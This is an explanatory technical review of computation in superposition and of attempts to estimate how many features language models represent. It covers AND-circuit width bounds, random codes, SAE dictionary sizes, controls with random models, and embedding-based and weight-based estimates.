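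The bound applies to an architecture that can compute any list, so a particular function with a regular pattern may need far fewer weights. The bound also relies on the order of the outputs, which is arbitrary inside a network as long as the next layer's weights match it. If the ANDs come from a million input features, counting sets of ANDs instead of ordered lists raises the limit in the example from 45 million to about 76 million. Adler and Shavit suggest a similar argument for language models based on reorderings of the training text, but they have not shown that different reorderings would produce models that behave differently.

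They also designed a network that comes close to the bound, using on the order of √M·log M neurons. It gives each AND a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and routes both of the AND's inputs there. Each neuron in the channel subtracts 1 from what it receives, so the ReLU passes a signal only if both inputs are active. Because channels overlap, a neuron sometimes receives inputs from two different ANDs and fires by mistake. Averaging over the channel makes these mistakes small, and a threshold removes them before the next layer. Features that appear in more than about M^(1/4) of the ANDs would cause too much overlap, so the network handles them separately.

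This design works for two active features. Extending it to k active features multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log m, which rules it out for the 25 or 50 active features in the earlier examples.

### Computing every pair

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the AND of every pair among m features. This is a single fixed function, so the counting argument places no limit on it.

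In this construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are active. The readout for a pair of features averages the outputs of the neurons that connect to both. If both features are active, all of these neurons fire. If only one is active, a neuron fires only when its subset contains another active feature, which is unusual when few features are active.

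For a fixed number of active features, the width a layer needs grows only as a power of log m if each feature has its own input, and roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Both are far below what Adler and Shavit's bound would require for m²/2 outputs. Shi and colleagues explain that the bound applies to a different task, in which the network must be able to compute any list of ANDs rather than one fixed collection. When a layer computes the AND of every pair, the layer that reads its output has to select the ones that matter, so the information about which to select must be in the reading layer's weights.

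The growth rates are also a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithm is raised to the eighth power, which for a million features gives about 25 billion neurons before any constant factors.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that every pairwise AND can be read out from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. The readout adds the outputs of the neurons to which the two features contribute with the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. When both features are active, same-sign contributions reinforce each other, so the ReLU outputs in the first group are larger on average. Otherwise, the two groups cancel on average. Finding an AND in a language model with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

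In a deep network, each layer passes its small errors on to the next, so Hänni and colleagues follow each AND layer with a correction layer that pushes readings back towards 0 and 1. A network of width d can then imitate a deep circuit with roughly d^1.5 features at each step, on nearly all inputs with few active features. The method can fail without a clear margin between active and inactive readings. They show that a vector can pass a storage test, with two features each separable by a threshold, and still be too noisy for any further layer to make the AND of those features separable.

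### Exact widths for a random code

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the constants for a random code with normally distributed components. To compute the AND of two features, a neuron adds their readings and compares the total with a threshold. Without interference, the total would be 0, 1 or 2, so the natural threshold is 3/2. The table gives the width needed for all pairs, in the limit where ln k is negligible next to ln m and for a realistic example.

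| Criterion | Threshold | Width in the limit | Width for m = 1 million, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | 3/2 | 16k ln m | about 14,200 |
| Almost no chance of any error | 3/2 | 8k ln m | about 13,000 |
| Expected number of errors near zero | Best | 4k ln m | about 9,800 |
| Almost no chance of any error | Best | 2k ln m | about 9,300 |

With the threshold at 3/2, most errors come from pairs with only one active feature. The total for such a pair should be 1, so an error occurs if interference adds more than 1/2. There are about km of these pairs, and the interference on each total has a variance of about 2k/d, so the expected number of errors is roughly km·exp(−d/16k). This becomes small once d exceeds 16k ln(km).

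The calculation treats the km pairs as separate chances of an error, but each pair's total is the sum of two of the same m readings. An error occurs only if the highest interference on an active feature and the highest on an inactive feature add up to more than 1/2. When few features are active, the active feature contributes little to this sum, and the inactive feature contributes about √(2k ln m/d). That contribution stays below 1/2 once d exceeds 8k ln m, half the width the calculation gives.

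Between these two widths, nearly every input produces no errors, yet the expected number of errors is large. A given pair is most likely to fail when both readings are too high by about 1/4. An active feature rarely has that much interference, but when one does, it causes an error with every inactive feature whose reading is also that much too high, and there may be thousands of them. A few inputs with huge numbers of errors therefore dominate the average. In an extreme simulation, with 1,024 active features out of more than 10¹⁹², all 4,096 random draws were free of errors, while the expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

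Li and colleagues describe the two criteria as a ball and a box. If we plot the interference on a pair's two features as a point in the plane, independent pairs would spread over a disc, but pairs built from shared readings fill a rectangle. A point beyond a diagonal line is an error. The disc extends further towards this line than the rectangle, so keeping the disc from crossing it takes more width.

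As with single features, a higher threshold helps because there are far fewer chances for a miss than for a false positive. In the limit, the threshold can move from 3/2 almost to 2, which doubles the margin against false positives and cuts the required width to a quarter.

The limiting constants exaggerate how much these choices matter at realistic sizes. The constants differ by a factor of eight, but for a million features with 50 active, the full formulas differ by a factor of only about 1.5. The corresponding formula for reading features one at a time gives about 3,200 dimensions. An AND needs nearly three times as many because the sum of the two lowest active readings must exceed the sum of the highest active and highest inactive readings. A network could avoid this by recovering the features individually before combining them, but that takes an extra layer with a neuron for every feature.

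The constant of 16 also holds for codes with other independent components, including the ±1 hypervectors of many VSAs. However, all these figures are only for the width of the stored vector. Each AND still needs its own neuron, so computing the AND of every pair among a million features would take about 500 billion neurons. The results would also be hard to store. Fifty active features make 1,225 active pairs, and a random code would need about 150,000 dimensions to hold them all, according to the best-threshold formula for reading features. A network can therefore keep only a small selection of the possible ANDs.

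### Do trained networks compute this way?

In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of sparse features. The network shared neurons among features instead of building a separate circuit for each. Shi and colleagues describe how one neuron could wrongly excite an output while another inhibited it, and a ReLU on the output removed any negative remainder. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Alistarh found output channels in small networks trained on pairwise ANDs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse connections that Hänni and colleagues designed.

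In another example, which turned out to be misleading, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, because its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traces the advantage to an unintended effect of the setup. The network received its inputs along random directions that overlapped slightly, and a connection around the neurons passed these overlaps to the output. The network was therefore effectively learning ReLU(f) + Mf, where M is a matrix that mixes small amounts of other features into each output. The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero. A network trained with the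 mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without the mixing. They have not fully worked out how the network uses M, but its low loss was not evidence of computation in superposition.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and changed the loss from squared error to the fourth power of the error. The network had computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the others under squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well under the new loss. Its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution that computes only half.

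Higher powers favour spreading errors out. Errors of 1 and 0 on two features have the same total squared error as two errors of 0.71, but twice the total fourth power. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents from 2.5 to 8, and all of them led to sharing. Their network also had a linear readout, which may be why squared error was not enough. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues likewise stored no more than d features when they had no ReLU on the output.

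### Designed and random codewords

The network trained on the fourth power gave each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven of the 50 neurons that fire when the feature is active. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The readout was close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, so it mostly inverted the encoding. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another feature's codeword of the same length. The largest output then belonged to the second feature in every case.

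They next rebuilt the network with only three adjustable numbers: one input weight for neurons in a codeword, another for all other neurons, and a scale for the readout. With the trained codewords, the loss was 1.13 times that of the original network. With random codewords of five neurons each, it was 1.90 times. Giving every neuron the same number of codewords lowered this to 1.67, and swapping neurons to reduce the overlaps between random codewords lowered it to 1.36. Doing both lowered it to 1.12, slightly below the loss with the trained codewords.

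Random codewords capture most of what training achieved, although a better arrangement helps. Because the loss is a fourth power, a loss ratio of 1.90 means errors are only about 17% larger. We would also expect arrangement to matter here, because there are just two features per neuron and the loss penalises the worst interference most.

Borobia and colleagues compared the losses more systematically by training 400 small networks. For each code, they calculated the number of active features at which a linear readout with a threshold must fail for at least one feature on some input. The table gives the averages for networks with twice as many features as neurons.

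| Width | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained random code | Fourth power relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.18 |

Squared error left some features with vectors so short that, at the larger widths, the features could not be read once two were active. The fourth-power codes did better than random ones at every width. The measure depends only on the code, so this gain comes from better feature vectors, not a better readout. The leverage ratio was within 2% of 1 for both kinds of code, so it hardly reflected the difference.

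Trained codes' advantage over random codes shrinks as the networks get wider. The limit for random codes grows almost exactly as √d, as we would expect of a guarantee that covers every input, while the limit for trained codes grows more slowly. If both trends continued, the two limits would meet at a width of about 3,000, far beyond the widths tested. Every network also trained for the same number of steps, and the widest ones may have needed more.

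### The stored sum or the weights?

The stored sum limits how many features can be active at once, while the weights limit how many different features a network can compute. Li and colleagues consider a network whose layers all add their outputs to one shared vector. They show that it is enough for the width to be proportional to the largest number of features active at any point, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of readings. Additional layers therefore need little extra width unless they increase the number of active features. But each layer adds its own weights, so the number of features the network can compute keeps growing with depth.

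Which limit a network reaches first depends on how rare its features are. The block in the earlier example could compute up to 45 million ANDs. With that many stored features, a random code of width 4,096 can have about 34 active before it averages one false positive per input, so each feature can be active in at most about one in 1.3 million inputs. If the features are more common than that, the network reaches the storage limit first. For example, if each feature is active once in a thousand inputs, the code can store about 60,000 features at the same false-positive rate, far fewer than the weights could compute. If the features are much rarer, like facts about obscure people, the network reaches the limit set by its weights first.

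A model with 32 such blocks has enough weights to compute about 1.2 billion ANDs. If all of these ANDs share one vector of the same width, the stored sum is the tighter limit unless each AND is active on fewer than about one in 43 million inputs. Adding blocks therefore makes the stored sum more likely to be the tighter limit, although a layer could free some room by subtracting features that later layers don't need.

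The weights still limit the network to computing far fewer features than the exponential number that storage theory allows. With ten features active at once, a random code of width 4,096 could store about 10²² features, but the 32 blocks could compute only about 10⁹ of them.

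## Estimates of how many features language models hold

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so every published count is indirect. Researchers have based counts on the sizes of SAE dictionaries, the overlaps between token vectors and the number of weights in a model. We can also solve the signal-to-noise bound for the number of stored features. The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because the methods count different things.

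### Dictionary sizes

The best-known figures come from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

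These dictionary sizes reflect a computing budget. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of entries grew roughly as a power of that budget, so a larger budget would have led to a larger dictionary regardless of how many features the model held.

Many of the entries were also dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead entries made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live entries.

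The share of dead entries depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE, so its rise may not mean that the largest dictionary was running out of features to find. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million entries and only 7% of them dead, while similar training without countermeasures can leave up to 90% dead.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs of the same design and size on language, vision, protein and genomic models. For every language model tested, at least one learning rate produced a dictionary with no dead entries, but for many vision and protein models, even the best learning rate left most entries dead. In ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead entries fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. The layers with many dead entries had some dimensions with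 large, nearly constant activations, so entries seem to die because of the shape of the activations, not because there are too few features.

The test for dead entries can also miss rare features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million, so a working entry for it would almost certainly count as dead.

The number of live entries also differs from the number of concepts, because larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. The smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. The larger dictionaries also added some new content. Both had a group of entries about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

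Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. This suggests that the model has more features than the dictionary has live entries. But a missing entry doesn't prove that the dictionary missed a feature, because a combination of entries can represent one concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

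More recent dictionaries for open models are often smaller. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. All five models have dictionaries of the same four sizes, from about 16,000 entries to about a million. The largest model presumably holds more features than the smallest, but the dictionary sizes do not reflect this difference.

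We also can't get a total for a whole model by adding up the counts from its layers. When McDougall and colleagues combined SAEs from several layers, they found that many entries stood for roughly the same concept, so they had to develop a method for skipping the duplicates.

### From concept frequency to dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues also studied which concepts get an entry. They took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated each word's frequency by searching for it in text similar to the SAEs' training data. To check whether a concept had an entry, they gave the model a prompt about it, had Claude describe the five most active entries, and asked a human rater whether any description specifically named the concept.

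The three dictionaries usually had entries for frequent concepts but not for rare ones. In each, a concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live entries. By extrapolation, a dictionary should need about a billion live entries to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the size of an SAE's dictionary and the rarity of the concepts it learns may be linked through Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. If SAEs learn concepts in order of frequency, the rarest concept in a dictionary with N live entries will have a frequency roughly proportional to 1/N.

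The rule gives the dictionary size needed to find a particular concept. To estimate the model's total, we would also need the frequency of the rarest concept it represents, which nobody has measured. If that concept appears once in 100 million tokens, the rule gives about 100 million entries, and if it appears once in 10 billion, about 10 billion. The extrapolation to a billion entries goes about 80 times beyond the largest dictionary in the study.

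It is also unclear whether the rule describes the model's training or the SAEs'. The SAEs were trained on text much like the model's own training data, so a rare concept may lack an entry because it appeared too rarely in the SAE's training text, even if the model represents it well.

Templeton and colleagues don't estimate the total. They think they are likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, and that finding them all in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite this work when they write that SAEs for language models always have fewer entries than the model has features. This is plausible for Claude 3 Sonnet because some known concepts have no entry in its SAEs, but that evidence doesn't include a count of the model's features.

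### Controls with random models and random directions

Treating the number of live entries as even a lower limit on the number of features assumes that each entry corresponds to something the model has learned. Researchers usually support this assumption by showing that people or language models can describe what activates the entries, but two sets of controls weaken that evidence.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Each SAE had 64 entries per dimension, with 32 active at a time. For 100 entries from each SAE, a language model described what activated the entry, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated that entry.

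In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, so the test detects some structure. One explanation they propose is that text is already a sparse combination of many things, and that random networks largely preserve this structure.

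The entries in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens at later layers, as we would expect of more abstract features. A count of describable entries doesn't reflect this difference, so an untrained network could appear to have as many features as a trained one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but restricted what the SAE could learn. Most of their main results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary of 73,728 entries, or 32 per dimension. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder could learn. In a looser version, each direction could change as long as its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

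The looser version did nearly as well as the fully trained SAE. With 160 entries active, it explained 79% of the variance, versus 85% for full training. In another SAE design, its descriptions scored 0.88, versus 0.90. It did at least as well as full training on a test that edits one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing the others.

However, a direction at the limit of 0.8 can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting value. Two random directions at this width typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The looser SAE could therefore learn a great deal about the model's features.

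The version with fully random directions, which is the cleaner control, explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. But when Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single entry that best detected a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, random and learned directions both had an accuracy of 0.70. They suggest that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance.

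Only 0.5% of the entries with random directions were dead. This result matters most for counting features because it shows that a dictionary can have more than 73,000 live entries even if none of its directions comes from the model.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE as many entries as there were features. When the features had very unequal frequencies, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%.

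The SAEs found almost only the most frequent features. From the frequencies in this test, we calculate that the most frequent 8% of features account for 55% of all activity, which helps explain how an SAE could reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the features. Missing them would affect a feature count much more than the reconstruction.

The test on artificial data was harder than the comparison with real SAEs suggests. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension to match their language-model SAEs, but interference depends on the number of active features per dimension, which was 0.2 in the artificial data and 0.07 in Gemma-2-2B with 160 active entries. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, even a readout using the true directions and a threshold of one half would produce about 420 false positives per input. The task was still possible, since one SAE design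 recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally frequent.

### Counts based on token embeddings

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions a model has room for, without training an SAE. Guha computes the cosine similarity between every pair of token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. The mean plus two standard deviations serves as the model's tolerance for overlap between unrelated directions, and Guha calculates how many directions fit within it.

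For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, the tolerance is 0.0645. At that tolerance, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula with its best proven constant allows about eight directions, although the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Guha generated 1,000 random codes of each size, kept the one with the smallest maximum overlap, and used the results to choose a better constant, which raised the count to 277.

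Finally, Guha used gradient descent to push sets of 2,000 to 32,000 directions apart. The largest overlap ε in these sets closely followed

m ≈ d · exp(dε²/1.293)

A version with more adjustable constants gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. Guha concludes that training has packed the embeddings far more tightly than random placement could.

The figure of eight reflects the looseness of the formula we saw earlier. The figure of 277 is about right for random directions, because from the distribution of their overlaps we would expect the first pair with an overlap above 0.0645 after drawing about 230 directions.

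But the comparison with 32,000 tokens holds random codes to a stricter limit than the embeddings meet. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula limits the largest overlap of any pair, while some pairs of embeddings exceed the mean plus two standard deviations. If the similarities were normally distributed, about 2% of pairs, or 12 million, would exceed that level. In a random code with 32,000 directions at this width, only about 19,000 pairs would overlap by more than 0.0645. By this measure, the embeddings are further from perpendicular than random directions, so the reported shortfall isn't evidence that training packs directions better than chance.

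We can also test the method on random codes, where we know the number of directions. Their overlaps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the tolerance is 2/√d, or 0.031 at a width of 4,096. The tolerance is the same for a thousand directions as for a billion. Guha's full formula gives about 86,000 directions in every case, so the method can't measure how many directions a code holds.

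Guha also finds that, among models with low tolerances, the larger ones tend to have lower tolerances, and suggests that they may favour reliability over capacity. But the tolerance of a random code also falls as width increases, so some of this trend would appear even if larger models did not favour reliability.

The estimates are extremely sensitive to the tolerance. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, but Llama 2 70B has a tolerance of 0.100 and an estimate of 8 × 10¹⁵ directions, while Llama 3.1 70B has a tolerance of 0.044 and an estimate of 44 million. The first estimate is nearly 200 million times the second. For Llama 2 7B, using three standard deviations instead of two to set the tolerance would raise the estimate from 40 million to about 60 billion if the mean is near zero.

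The estimate also depends on the formula. The simpler formula gives 2.2 billion directions for Llama 2 7B, over 50 times as many as the full one, although both fit the optimised sets well. They diverge because they are extrapolated far beyond the experiment. Even the full formula's estimate of 40 million is more than a thousand times the size of the largest set tested. Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a rule of thumb and the absolute values are unreliable, and recommends using the estimates to compare models. But the gap between the estimates for the two 70B models makes even comparisons doubtful.

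Guha describes the step from embeddings to features as a further hypothesis. It is supported by the argument that embeddings and features share one space and that the model's weights act on both through inner products. But Guha also found that when a model has separate input and output vectors for a token, the two are nearly perpendicular. If the geometry changes this much between input and output, the embeddings may be a poor guide to the layers in between.

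The method also gives no usable count for models such as Gemma-2-2B, whose tolerance of 0.35 is too high for the formula. Nearly all of these models use the same vectors for input and output, so their high tolerance may reflect what the output requires.

A model's input at each position contains a single token embedding, while its later activations contain many features at once. Overlap that is harmless with one embedding may cause errors when many features are active. If no overlap exceeds 0.0645, a threshold of one half is guaranteed to give correct readings only for up to seven active features. Guha's estimate describes how many directions one optimiser could fit within the tolerance and doesn't include the number of active features, although Guha calls it an upper bound on usable directions.

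Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a much larger number. They estimate that their synthetic benchmark has a similar level of superposition to a model the size of Gemma-2-2B with a billion features. But they compare only the average largest overlap described earlier, so the billion isn't an estimate of how many features the model has.

### Inverting the signal-to-noise bound

The signal-to-noise bound includes the number of active features, so we could try to solve it for the number of stored features. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304. If 70 equally strong features are active and the threshold is one half, the standard deviation of the interference is √(70/2,304), or about 0.17, and about one in 485 inactive features produces a false positive. That means about 34 false positives per input among 16,384 features and about 2,160 among 1,048,576.

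If we allow only one false positive per input, the estimate is 485 features, far fewer than the 2,304 that would fit in perpendicular directions. If we raise the threshold to 0.75 and allow seven false positives and about five misses, the estimate rises to more than 800,000. Because the error rate changes so quickly with the threshold, a small change in the errors we allow changes the estimate greatly.

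The number of active features has an even greater effect, and for an SAE the experimenter sets it. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with about a million entries on the same layers of Gemma 3 27B, using a penalty that pushes the average number of active entries towards a target. According to Guha's list of models, the model's width is 5,376. The table shows the bound for each target, with a threshold of one half.

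| Target number of active entries | Predicted false positives among a million features | Stored features that give one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Practically none | More than 10³⁰ |
| 50 | 0.1 | About 9 million |
| 150 | About 1,400 | About 700 |

The model is the same in every row, so at most one of these counts could be right. To use the bound this way, we would need the number of features active in the model itself, which the number of active SAE entries doesn't measure.

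The bound also assumes that all active features are equally strong, but results from Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs make this doubtful. If 160 of 73,728 features were active at equal strength in a random code of width 2,304, even the best threshold would result in about 80 errors per input. Yet their SAE with 160 active entries explained 85% of the variance. Better-arranged directions probably don't explain this, since the released dictionaries examined earlier had slightly more average interference than random codes.

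Unequal strengths could account for much of the gap, because interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths. Suppose 10 of the 160 features have a strength of 1 and the other 150 have a strength of 0.2. The squares add up to 16, so the interference equals that from 16 features of strength 1. The ten strong features are easy to read, and they make up more than 60% of the total squared strength. The 150 weak ones are hard to identify, but mistakes about them add little error to the reconstruction.

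Correlations between features could reduce the effective number further, and some SAE entries may not correspond to features. We can't tell from the mismatch alone which of these explanations apply.

### Ceilings from weights and stored information

A model's weights must also limit how many features it can learn. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, compares the sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries with the model's width. Anthropic hasn't published the width, so the post assumes that it is about 12,000, as in GPT-3. On that assumption, the largest dictionary has about 2,800 entries per dimension.

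A commenter on the post guesses that the width is closer to 8,192, the width of Llama 70B. The commenter cites theory and experiments in which the number of things a model can store grows with the square of its width. The square of 8,192 is about 67 million, so the commenter considers 34 million entries reasonable. With a width of 12,288, the same rule would give about 151 million.

The rule describes a rate of growth, so setting its constant to 1 is arbitrary. The previous section's counting argument for computed features includes a constant. For one block of width 8,192, with four neurons per dimension and 8 bits per weight, it allows up to about 166 million ANDs. A model has many blocks, and the features in the middle of a model can come from any earlier block.

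Other ways of estimating the number of features give very different totals. A model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192 could have at most 8.5 million features if each needed its own independently learned direction, with one weight per dimension. If instead the model had memorised 6 billion bits and each feature accounted for 12 of them, it would have 500 million features.

The first of these figures is not a true ceiling, because a model can build directions from shared parts instead of learning each one separately, as when it combines a feature for a region with one for a type of city. The second depends on how many bits we assign to a feature, and there is no standard way to decide that. A feature that depends on a few existing ones might need few additional bits, while one that recognises a complicated pattern might need thousands.

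The number of weights limits how a very large feature count can be interpreted. A dictionary of a billion entries at a width of 8,192 would contain about 8 trillion numbers, more than a hundred times the number of weights in a 70-billion-weight model. If such a model had a billion features, most of their directions would have to be combinations of a much smaller set of learned components. Whether to count the billion combinations or only the components would then be partly a matter of definition.

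### What each number counts

The table collects the main figures. The last three rows are for a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192.

| Figure | Basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | Largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues for Claude 3 Sonnet | Entries that the researchers chose to train for one layer |
| 12 million | The same dictionary | Entries active at least once in 10 million tokens |
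| 1 billion | Extrapolation by Templeton and colleagues | Live entries needed to find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens |
| 16 million | SAE for GPT-4, reported by Shi and colleagues | Entries that the researchers chose to train, including 7% dead ones |
| 73,728 | Random-direction control of Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B | Entries with directions unrelated to the model, nearly all of them live |
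| 40 million | Guha, for Llama 2 7B | Directions that an optimiser might fit within a tolerance taken from token embeddings |
| 700 to more than 10³⁰ | Signal-to-noise bound for Gemma 3 27B | Equally strong features in a random code that give one false positive, with 150 to 10 active |
| 67 million | Square of the width | A rate of growth with its unknown constant set to 1 |
| 8.5 million | Number of weights divided by the width | Directions that the model could learn independently |
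| 500 million | 6 billion memorised bits at 12 bits per feature | Features that would account for the assumed amount of information |
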